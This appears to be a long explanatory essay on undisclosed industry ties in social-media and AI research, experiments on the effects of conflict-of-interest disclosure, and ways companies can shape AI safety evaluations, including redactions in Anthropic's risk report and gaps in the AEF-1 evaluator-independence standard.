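Readers could identify a company tie from the paper itself in 20% of the sample (about 59 papers). In 49% (about 145 papers), the auditors found a tie that the authors should have disclosed, so more than half of the papers with a tie contained no sign of it. Of the papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

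The gap is too large to be due to chance. If the 295 papers were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for the 49% figure and five for the 20% figure. Mistakes about what counts as a tie could shift these figures much more.

Half the papers had a tie, but not necessarily half the researchers, as with company authors in language research. The auditors found the ties concentrated in a select group of scientists with long-lasting relationships with the companies. This makes the problem easier to correct, since a journal could start with the people whose names recur. Omitting a long relationship is also harder to excuse as an oversight than omitting a single old grant.

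The auditors suggest that authors and journals issue corrections. They also want independent researchers to say more than "no competing interests", for example by stating that no social media company has funded, employed or collaborated with them. This would help because the usual phrase is unreliable in this sample.

The auditors have industry ties of their own, which they disclose in detail. One of them was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 but received no money from it. Google and Meta paid for accommodation at two conferences that some of them attended, and two of them gave a paid talk at Amazon. Two of them belong to a research centre that has received funding and cloud credits from Microsoft, one of the four companies in the audit.

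### Whether past collaboration counts

Many researchers would consider a grant from Meta a competing interest, but not a paper they once wrote with someone who worked there. The audit's headline figure of 49% includes both kinds of tie. If journals did not require authors to declare past collaborations, that figure would overstate how often disclosure rules were broken, even if it understated how common ties were.

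Springer Nature's policy does not make clear whether authors must declare that they have written a paper with someone who works for a company they are studying. Its examples of authors' interests include grants, salaries, shares, consulting fees, advisory boards and mentoring, but not co-authorship with a company's staff. However, the list is explicitly incomplete, and it covers "professional interests" and personal relationships. The policy is clearer about editors, who should step aside from some papers, for instance because they have published with one of the authors. Springer Nature thus recognises that co-authorship can affect judgment.

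The rules at PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, were similarly broad. The 2020 version of its *Editorial & Journal Policies* required authors to disclose any association that others could reasonably perceive as a financial or personal competing interest. It also set a 48-month limit, which applied to reviewers who had collaborated with the authors. Applying the same period to an author's work with Meta is sensible, but an author could have read the policy in good faith without inferring that the period applied to such work.

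Suppose Hanna Weiss wrote a paper in 2024 with two engineers from Marlowe AI but took no money from the company. She would still have had access to its staff and perhaps its data, and might hope for both again. Readers of her next paper on the company's chatbot would want to know about the collaboration. But failing to mention it would be a much weaker sign of concealment than failing to mention a salary. The best solution would be to report money and collaboration separately, and for journals to say explicitly whether they want both disclosed.

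### Whether a tie to one company matters for a paper on another

A researcher with a Google grant might write about Twitter. Under Springer Nature's policy, the test is whether the funder could gain or lose financially from the publication. Google owns YouTube, so it could gain from a paper that made a rival look bad, but it could also lose if the findings led to regulation of every platform. A reader who learned of the grant would therefore not know which way to adjust for possible bias.

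Medical editors ask authors to declare ties to every company whose products the topic affects. That rule suits research on recommendation algorithms or teenagers' mental health, which could affect the whole industry. It is less convincing when someone who used to work at Microsoft writes about how rumours spread on Twitter. Microsoft owns LinkedIn but has little stake in such a paper. An audit that counted only ties to the company under study would probably produce a figure below 49%, but it would miss the interest that competitors share in avoiding regulation.

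### Editors and reviewers

In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported coming across academics who edited or reviewed research relevant to a company that had given them substantial funding. The audit checked systematically for such ties among the editors of the 295 papers and the reviewers whom journals had named, and found that they were common. Counting authors, editors and reviewers together, the auditors estimate that about 80% of the papers had an industry tie.

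The 80% is an estimate because journals do not always name reviewers. It also depends heavily on how many people are involved in each paper. If 51% of papers had no author with a tie and 20% had no ties at all, then about 61% of the papers without author ties had an editor or reviewer with one. With one editor and three reviewers per paper, an independent 21% chance of a tie for each person would be enough to produce that figure, so it does not necessarily mean that industry dominates the system. A journal that used more reviewers would look less independent by this measure, even if it chose them in the same way.

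Funding is especially hard to trace for editors. The audit's detection rate for them was only 14%, or about one funded editor in seven, so an uncorrected count leaves out most of them. Dividing the count by 14% corrects for this but magnifies chance differences in what a search finds. If a search of 100 editors found five with funding, the estimate would be 36, but if it happened to find three or eight, the estimate would be 21 or 57. The low rate is good evidence that public data miss many ties among editors, but a poor basis for a precise figure.

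A tie also does not show that an editor treated a paper leniently. An editor with a past grant from Meta may know more about social media than anyone else on the board, and the grant may not have affected the decision. The auditors did not compare how editors with and without ties judged similar papers.

Journals already try to keep editors from handling their collaborators' papers, with mixed results. Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan (2023), in *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective*, studied half a million papers from six publishers. At PNAS, 10.5% of papers had an editor who had written with one of the authors in the previous 48 months. In 2011, PNAS banned editors from handling papers by people they had collaborated with in the past 24 months, and the share of such papers fell from 10.3% to 8.5%. In 2014, it extended the ban to 48 months, with no detectable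 effect. Journals are unlikely to do better with company grants, because these are harder to find than co-authorship, which anyone can check in a publication database.

Journals can often replace a conflicted editor. For more than 70% of the papers with an editor-author tie, Liu and colleagues found another member of the editorial board who had no tie to the authors and whose expertise was a closer match. For the rest, the journal would have had to accept a less suitable editor. Excluding everyone with a company tie could make it harder to find qualified editors and reviewers in a field where many leading researchers have such ties. A journal could instead make sure that at least one reviewer was independent, but it would need to know which reviewers have ties.

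### Attention and topics

Papers with industry ties received more attention than others from academics, policymakers, journalists and social media users. This suggests that simply counting industry-funded papers understates their reach, which matters for the dispute among philosophers about whether a few such papers can do much harm. But the auditors acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the ties or the attention came first. Companies may prefer to work with scientists who are already famous and would get attention anyway.

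Industry ties were also associated with less research on the effects of platform-wide features. The auditors compared papers on platform dynamics, which are likely to reveal harms from the platforms themselves, with papers on why people share misinformation, which focus more on users. There were nearly twice as many misinformation papers, but each received about half as many academic citations, so the two groups had similar citation totals. The misinformation papers received considerably more public attention in total.

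The auditors think company funding may have contributed to the larger number of misinformation papers, but say they cannot definitively show that it redirected research. Industrial selection could produce the same pattern without changing any scientist's topic. Company funding may also have played no part. Governments and charities had their own reasons to pay for research on misinformation after the 2016 American election. Platforms have also long given researchers more data on what users share than on what the algorithms show them, so even a scientist who never took company money would have found it easier to study users. Limiting data in this way would still be company influence, but a funding statement would not reveal it.

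A better test would follow the same researchers over time. If their topics moved away from platform design after their first company grant, while those of similar researchers without grants did not, redirection would be the more likely explanation. If the topics already differed before the grant, selection would be more likely. Even a shift after the grant would not prove that the grant caused it, because a researcher may decide to change topics before applying.

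Documents released in a lawsuit against Meta give some evidence of intent. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they contain plans to work with the National Academies on young people's mental health and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions" in the assessment. If Meta could not influence that work enough, it planned to turn to another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". The auditors found the same kind of gap in the literature. The documents make deliberate steering more plausible, but they do not show that it produced the pattern in these 295 papers. O'Connor is also not a neutral reader of the documents, because he helped to conduct the audit.

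### Replies

As of early December 2026, no journal or company appears to have published a formal reply to the audit, and the audit itself does not seem to have been published in a journal. When O'Connor wrote about it in late October, she still linked to the preprint.

O'Connor reports that academics, many of whom have funding from technology companies or collaborators there, called the auditors' work polemical and asked them to tone it down. The academics also said that social media is less harmful than tobacco or oil, and that their friends at Meta are good people and good researchers. By her account, none of them disputed the counts, though they might put their case better than her summary does.

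An exchange in PNAS is more substantial, although it predates the audit and concerns other work. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) responded to an article that had described recent research with platforms as giving industry partners control over how variables were coded. They strongly disagreed with that description but agreed that companies should not have so much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories make their findings harder to replicate, and that reviewers cannot properly assess this reliance unless the academics disclose it.

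The audit does not settle that dispute, because it measures whether a tie existed, not what the company did. A researcher with an undeclared grant might use none of Meta's data, while one who declared every grant could still use Meta's definition of political content without saying so. To learn about that use, readers would need something like the sponsor-role statement that FAccT once required, extended to cover who built the measurements.

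### An equivalent for AI papers

Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of AI papers. Existing studies have counted company affiliations in language research, funders in acknowledgements, and company money on professors' CVs. None searched for authors' other ties and compared them with what the authors had declared.

The percentages from social media research would be a poor guide to what a similar audit of AI research would find. Many AI papers list company employers under authors' names, so more of the ties would already be visible. Much AI research also proposes methods rather than assessing a particular company's product, which makes it harder to say which ties are relevant. And AI researchers depend less on companies for some kinds of data, since anyone can download an open-weight model or pay to question a chatbot. They may depend more on companies for computing power,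 but the audit's method would often miss this unless the authors acknowledged it.

The reasons for not disclosing ties probably apply better to AI research, since Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both fields. If social media researchers think an old grant is irrelevant to their work, AI researchers who have had similar grants may well think so too.

NeurIPS would be a good place to try a similar audit. An auditor could select papers that test a named company's model, then look up the authors in OpenReview, company award lists and the acknowledgements of their earlier papers. The disclosure period would be easier to apply than Springer Nature's because it runs back from submission, and the conference publishes its submission deadline. The definition of a conflict would be narrower, because NeurIPS asks about financial relationships. An author who had only written a paper with Google staff would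 not have to disclose that collaboration, so an auditor who counted it, as the social media study did, would overstate non-compliance.

Outsiders could not repeat the audit's analysis of reviewers for machine learning conferences, because these conferences normally keep reviewers' names secret. The program chairs could, since they know who reviewed each paper and can see the reviewers' employment histories. They could publish the share of product evaluations that had a reviewer with a tie to the product's maker, without naming anyone.

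## Experiments on how people use disclosures

Even if authors declared every tie, readers and reviewers would still have to decide how to use the information. Researchers have studied this in experiments for more than twenty years, mostly with students who advise each other and doctors who read about made-up drugs. Disclosure made little or no difference in several of these experiments, and in the best known it left the people it was meant to protect worse off.

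### Advisers who disclose a conflict

For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had 147 Carnegie Mellon University students play a game with jars of coins. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, and earned more the closer their estimates were to its true value. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a suggested value in writing.

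Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, so they had no conflict of interest. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. About half of the estimators whose adviser had this second incentive read a note about it, in large bold type, directly under the adviser's suggestion. The others knew nothing about the incentive.

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. The full results are in Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

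| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested values about $3.30 above their private estimates. When the conflict was disclosed, they suggested values about $7.10 above them. Estimators who knew of the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who did not, and this difference could be due to chance. Their errors were significantly larger and their earnings were lower, though the difference in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

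One flaw in the experiment was that students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, and the errors were larger only because individual guesses varied so much. Cain concedes that someone who sensibly discounted the advice could have ended up further from the correct answer.

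He and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 participants. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. They had a photograph, a map and details such as the floor area, while advisers also had the tax valuation and the prices of comparable houses. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict copied out the disclosure by hand.

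Advisers with a conflict gave suggestions $31,351 above their private estimates when the conflict was not disclosed and $51,562 above them when it was. This time estimators clearly discounted the advice more after disclosure, by $25,609 on average instead of $11,216, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Estimators earned $0.87 a round with disclosure, $1.37 without it, and $1.86 when the adviser had no conflict.

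The fall in earnings was statistically significant, but the rise in the average guess, from $221,209 to $229,605, was not. Earnings are also a coarse measure, since an estimator whose guess was off by $26,000 earned nothing, the same as one who was off by $100,000. The evidence that disclosure made the advice worse is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much harm the worse advice did.

### Moral licence and strategic exaggeration

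Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. One is moral licence. Most advisers feel some duty to be honest, but they feel less guilty about misleading a client they have warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect the client to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate.

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out a problem with strategic exaggeration as an explanation. An adviser who profits from higher guesses and has no scruples should exaggerate as much as possible whether or not the client knows about the conflict of interest. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested the two mechanisms separately and got mixed results. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned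 it down because they thought obvious exaggeration would lose them the client's trust.

The evidence for moral licence was stronger. Participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. However, their own behaviour might not match these judgements.

Neither mechanism explains why estimators discounted too little. One likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States (281 million). Before answering, the students considered a suggestion of either 422 million or 141 million. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

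Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two die rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much on average as the other. Some advisers would win a roll of their own only if the chooser picked the worse option. When these advisers recommended the worse option, 52% of choosers complied if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt that they ought to help the adviser and that refusing would look like an accusation.

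This last effect probably matters little for published research, because readers can ignore a paper without facing its author. In the experiment, the effect shrank when choosers learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. Moral licence is a more plausible risk. Hanna Weiss, the invented professor, may feel freer to write a confident conclusion about Marlowe AI's chatbot once she has declared her job there.

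But none of these experiments involved researchers writing papers. An adviser in the coin game could add $7 to a number without having to justify it, whereas a scientist has to get an exaggerated claim past reviewers and may have a reputation to lose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers did have reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse. They add that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

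### When disclosure helps

Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence from other experiments that disclosure may work better if people can punish biased advisers, or if they receive many rounds of feedback and so learn how much to discount the advice. They doubt that either is practical in most real situations, where bias is hard to identify and people rarely find out what the right answer was. The coin and house experiments gave only two or three rounds of feedback, which did not noticeably help.

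A second opinion is more promising. In another of Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's 2011 experiments, people who heard only from an adviser with a conflict accepted most of the advice, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. People who also heard from an adviser without a conflict gave the conflicted advice less weight, but only if they knew which adviser had the conflict, received both pieces of advice together, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased.

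Readers of AI research seldom have this advantage. An independent test of Marlowe AI's chatbot might appear months after Weiss's paper, if at all, and may measure different things. A journalist or official who put both results side by side would probably help readers use the disclosure more than a longer disclosure would.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the experiments with encouraging results made it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing the conflict was deliberately lying. Cain helped to run the experiments on the other side of this dispute, so he has an intellectual stake in it, but the criticism applies well to research on AI safety. A researcher with a tie to a company is more likely to choose a lenient definition of harm in good faith than to lie about the results, and readers are much less likely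 to notice a lenient definition than a lie.

### Doctors reading about drug trials

Experiments in which students guess the value of coins are a poor guide to how professionals read research. Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues (2012) tested how doctors respond to a trial's funding, in a study described in *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist. They recruited 269 American specialists in internal medicine and gave them abstracts about three invented drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The abstracts described trials of high, medium or low quality, and either named a large drug company as the funder, named NIH, or mentioned no funding. The combinations of drug, quality and funding made 27 versions, of which each doctor read three.

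The doctors recognised the differences in quality. But whatever a trial's quality, they had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug if a company had funded the trial. MM&M reported that the gap was wider when industry-funded trials were compared with NIH-funded ones than with trials whose abstracts mentioned no funder. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down industry-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were good or bad.

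According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, this worried him and his colleagues, who thought that a trial's credibility should depend more on its rigour than on its funding. The Incidental Economist, a blog, defended the doctors. Companies have withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished and hired ghostwriters, and a reader can't detect any of this from an abstract. If these problems are more common in industry-funded research, doctors have reason to discount even a trial that looks excellent, though nobody knows by how much. The blog noted that three of the nine authors had declared payments from drug companies or their trade association, but did not treat this as a reason to doubt the study.

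The doctors may have reacted more strongly than they would at work. Each saw all three kinds of funding in quick succession and could easily have guessed the purpose of the study. They also knew that doctors are supposed to distrust industry. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) raise both objections to studies of this kind in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*. They add that when researchers made the purpose less obvious by showing each person only one abstract, information about conflicts did not affect how credible people found the research.

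Other trials have found that disclosure has little effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists considered a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug equally reliable and relevant whether or not the abstract disclosed industry funding. They were more critical when the result was positive. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received industry money found the trial more credible, while those with more scientific experience found it less credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure greatly affected their confidence in a study's conclusions.

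The studies covered different drugs, countries and kinds of doctor, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. But an editor could not use them to predict whether readers will respond to a disclosure, let alone whether they will respond by the right amount.

### Reviewers at a medical journal

From June 2014 to January 2018, John and colleagues ran a randomised trial using real manuscripts, rather than invented abstracts, within the normal reviewing process of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Reviewers there do not know who wrote a paper and do not usually see the authors' disclosures, much as at NeurIPS. For the trial, software emailed the disclosures to about half the reviewers within a day of sending them the manuscript. It alternated between reviewers of the same paper so that the researchers could compare scores for identical work.

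The main analysis covered 888 manuscripts, each with at least one reviewer who had received the disclosures and one who had not. Reviewers scored each manuscript's overall desirability for publication from 1 to 5.

| Manuscripts | Without disclosures | With disclosures | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.70 | 2.74 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| With declared conflicts | 2.85 | 2.96 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
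| No declared conflicts | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| With company funding | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

Reviewers who knew of a conflict gave, if anything, slightly higher scores. Ratings of specific qualities, such as methods and objectivity, also hardly changed. The journal's editors had previously said that the smallest difference that would change their decision on a paper was about 0.4 points, and the trial was large enough to rule out a fall of that size.

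The row on company funding matters most, because many of the declared ties were to governments, charities or universities, and few reviewers would distrust a paper over a government grant. Only 115 manuscripts had company funding, so the study could have missed a small effect, but the confidence interval for these manuscripts excludes a fall of 0.4 points.

In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received disclosures by email remembered them. Reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them if they knew about them. Yet when John and colleagues asked what score they would have given in the other half of the trial, their average answer was almost the same as the average score they had actually given. Of the 221 who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said that the disclosure had not affected them at all.

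One explanation is that the journal gave reviewers no guidance on whether to recommend rejection, look harder at the methods or ask for another expert. Some reviewers may also have made the right adjustment, trusting a company-funded paper less if its results favoured the company and more if they did not. These changes could have cancelled out in the average. The trial did not separate papers by whether the results suited the funder.

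The trial took place at a single journal, and John and colleagues did not analyse the text of the reviews. The editors saw every disclosure, so the trial could not test whether disclosure helps them. It also could not test deterrence, because all authors had to fill in the form whether or not their reviewers would see it.

Even so, the result weakens the case for simply passing disclosures to reviewers at machine learning conferences. John and colleagues suggest that editors could instead assign an extra reviewer or a methods expert to papers with serious conflicts. Program chairs could do the same if they collected disclosures at submission.

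### Trust in AI research

There is much less evidence on how people respond to disclosures in AI research. Lab Manager's *Public Skeptical of Research If Tied to a Company* reports a Michigan State University study in which many people distrusted health research if a company was a partner, even one with a good reputation. In an Australian National University article, a researcher named Eom warns that the public could come to associate AI research with the interests of the companies that pay for it. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, but it did not vary who funded the work.

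A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could send each participant one abstract of a study testing a chatbot's medical advice, and randomly vary whether the chatbot's maker or a public agency funded the study, whether the test was strong or weak, and whether the chatbot passed. If 60% of people would rely on the publicly funded study and 50% on the company-funded one, about 770 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding out whether people discount company-funded studies more when the test is weak than when it is strong would take several times as many. Ideally the participants would include machine learning reviewers, journalists and officials, because they use such papers for different purposes.

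### How much to discount a favourable result

An experiment can measure how much readers discount a result, but it can show whether they discount it correctly only if someone knows the right answer. The earlier comparison of tied and independent teams assumed error rates that readers rarely know. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all medical chatbots are safe, and that independent studies reach a favourable verdict on 85% of the safe ones and 15% of the dangerous ones. Among 100 chatbots, there would be on average 42.5 correct favourable verdicts and 7.5 mistaken ones, so a reader who sees a favourable independent study should be 85% confident that the chatbot is safe.

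Fifty in 100 independent studies are favourable in this example. Suppose that among company-funded studies the figure is 64 in 100, roughly the ratio that the Cochrane review found for results on effectiveness in medicine. A reader who knew both rates would still not know how much to discount, because at least three explanations fit them:

| Why 64% of funded studies are favourable | Confidence after one favourable funded study |
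|---|---|
| Lenient tests: they pass 95% of safe chatbots and 33% of dangerous ones | 74% |
| Hidden failures: the tests are sound, but companies publish only 56% of unfavourable results | 85% |
| Better products: the tests are sound, but 70% of the chatbots that companies submit are safe | 93% |

The reader should be 11 percentage points less confident than after an independent study if the tests are lenient, but eight points more confident if companies submit only their better products. Withholding unfavourable results doesn't change the value of a single published study, as long as each chatbot is studied only once, but it misleads a reader who counts published studies to judge how safe chatbots are in general. If a company tests each chatbot twice and publishes a favourable result whenever it gets one, the confidence that result justifies falls to 78%.

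Readers cannot tell from a bare disclosure which explanation is correct, and nobody appears to have measured the equivalents of the 50% and 64% rates for studies of AI safety. However honest Weiss was, she could not supply them, because they are rates across hundreds of studies and she has written one.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether Kesselheim's doctors were right to discount rigorous trials as much as weak ones. If industry-funded trials look better because of lenient methods, a rigorous design should remove much of the problem, and rigorous trials deserve a smaller discount. But if companies repeat trials and hide the failures, a published trial's rigour is much less reassuring, and the doctors' suspicion makes more sense.

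## Influence on AI safety findings that disclosure does not show

Lenient tests and unpublished failures can make company-funded research look favourable without anyone lying about a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe these and several other ways companies shape research, usually without fraud. Most of their examples come from social media, tobacco and oil, so they apply to AI only by analogy. There is less direct evidence about AI companies. Some of it emerged in 2026 from disputes over a forum of outside evaluators and a United Nations scientific panel, both of which present themselves as independent of the industry.

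### Results that companies keep to themselves

A disclosure statement appears in a published paper, so it does not cover research that a company never publishes. Suppose Marlowe AI's staff had already found that its chatbot gives dangerous advice. Hanna Weiss, the invented professor, could list every payment and friendship in her paper without mentioning the finding, because she might never have heard of it.

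Companies in other industries have kept such results secret for decades. In the late 1970s, ExxonMobil's researchers accurately forecast global warming, and the company chose not to disclose their forecasts. More recently, four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children who used its virtual-reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

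The best evidence from AI comes from the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two "seems plausible". METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that summer's models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for an early warning.

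The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left readers more certain than the company was. A competing-interests statement would not have helped, because every reader knew who had written the report.

Companies may punish employees who want to publish unwelcome work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models, although Google said she had resigned. The public knows about this case because she refused, and would probably not have heard about it if she had quietly withdrawn the paper.

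A company can also publish only the findings that favor it. Meta has published studies reporting that Facebook helped people grieve, live longer and vote. These studies may all be correct, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study in which a measure against hate speech failed, and it seems unlikely that every measure worked.

A weaker example, from AI, is a collaboration described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It let outsiders test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google their questions. The collaborators published the method but no score for the model. They may have wanted only to demonstrate the technique, so the missing score is not evidence that the model did badly. Still, even with full disclosure of Google's role, readers would not know how its model performed.

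### Choices in the design of a test

If a company funds a lenient test, even a perfect disclosure only names the company. Readers have to spot the leniency themselves, which often requires knowing the subject well. In a study by Twitter, for example, notes from a crowd-sourced fact-checking scheme reduced engagement with misleading posts. The researchers measured the reduction only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing was over.

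The data a company supplies can limit the design of an outside study before it begins. In a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, four outside laboratories are to receive data on teenage users but are not allowed to request the content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four laboratories could not find that difference, even if they were completely honest and open.

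METR's work at Anthropic suggests how much the choice of analysis can change a result in AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR published the range, but a company that preferred a high or low figure could have reported only that end of it without inventing any data.

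This is evidence that someone could improperly influence AI safety findings in ways that disclosure does not show, but not that anyone has. The closest to a documented case in AI is still the audit of Pymetrics's hiring software, for which Pymetrics itself set the criteria.

### Who gets funded, and for what

In industrial selection, a company supports researchers whose honest methods already suit it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite drug companies that funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The funding made many of those scientists prominent in their field.

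A company can shift a field's findings by funding laboratories whose methods already favour it, and disclosure does not let readers correct for this. Suppose ten laboratories each publish four papers a year, and each paper tests one chatbot. Five laboratories use a lenient test that 80% of chatbots pass, and five use a strict one that 40% pass, so 24 of the 40 papers (60%) are favourable. If a company then funds the five lenient laboratories and their output doubles, 40 of 60 papers (67%) are favourable. Readers could use the disclosures to exclude every funded paper, but this would not recover the original 60%, because only the strict laboratories' papers would remain, and 8 of those 20 (40%) are favourable.

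No study appears to have tested for industrial selection in AI research. Counts of the company funding listed on professors' CVs show that companies could select researchers on a large scale, but not that they choose them for their methods.

Funders can also influence which topics researchers study. Fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, which drew attention to consumers. In AI, the main evidence is testimony. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* draws on a survey of the coalition's members, who take no money from large technology companies. Researchers described cuts in American government funding and a growing dependence on funders close to Silicon Valley. They said these funders prefer to pay for work on distant catastrophes and AI sentience, while money for research on discrimination, disinformation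 and job losses is running out.

The members have an obvious interest in getting more money for their own topics, and a survey of them cannot measure where funding went. But large donors openly set topics. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major charitable funder of AI safety research, invited proposals in three areas of AI evaluation, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. One area was testing whether AI agents have abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe.

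Donors normally choose which topics to fund, and it is not clear that this choice helps AI companies. Research on catastrophic risk could lead to stricter regulation than research on biased hiring software, but it could also make the companies' products sound more powerful than they are. As with the soda company's research on exercise, readers could not tell from a funding line which other subjects went unfunded.

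### Permission to look inside

Social media companies have shown how much they can influence research by controlling access to data. Researchers in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for data. They had written several papers before it emerged that the data left out nearly half the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate. X told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month.

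Anyone can pay to question a commercial chatbot, but outsiders need the company's consent to see its training methods, internal monitoring or unreleased models. In the coalition's survey, 72% of independent AI researchers named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier.

METR had unusually good access for its study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews. As usual, METR took no payment but had free use of the company's models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to tell readers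 about the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted information.

METR's disclosure is about as full as an evaluator could make, yet readers still have to take the main finding largely on trust. They also cannot know whether METR softened a sentence because it hoped to come back next year, and METR itself might not know.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that test AI systems or study how to test them, has tried to define when an evaluator is independent. Transluce, a nonprofit, founded and chairs the forum, and its *Governance* page dates the forum's standard, AEF-1, to December 4, 2025. METR (2025) reported that its staff contributed to the standard, so some of the people who wrote the rules work for organisations that follow them.

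AEF-1 consists of conditions and a checklist that evaluators fill in. People involved in the forum sent it to Joe Bak-Coleman, the first author of the 2025 paper. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he quotes its main clauses and argues that they leave large gaps.

| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | What Bak-Coleman says it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Evaluators report whether staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
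| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by a competitor |
| Ownership | Evaluators disclose any stake that a competitor holds in them | A stake is disclosed but not forbidden |
| Donors | No disclosure of donors' own investments | Donors who own part of an AI company |
| Future access | No rule that removes the incentive | Evaluators who want another invitation |

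The most convincing criticism is that the checklist asks only about jobs that staff hold at the time of the evaluation, whereas NeurIPS's rules cover the previous 36 months and PNAS's the previous 48. Bak-Coleman found that one member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" on the checklist. He also cites a consultant to OpenAI who later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of an OpenAI model, and a former OpenAI employee who worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI.

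However, his source for the job talks is METR's own report, which disclosed them even though the checklist had no question about them. AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a conscientious evaluator would read it to cover a job offer. The gap in the checklist still matters because less conscientious evaluators can complete it truthfully and look independent. Adding a question about the past three years and current negotiations would fix this with almost no effort.

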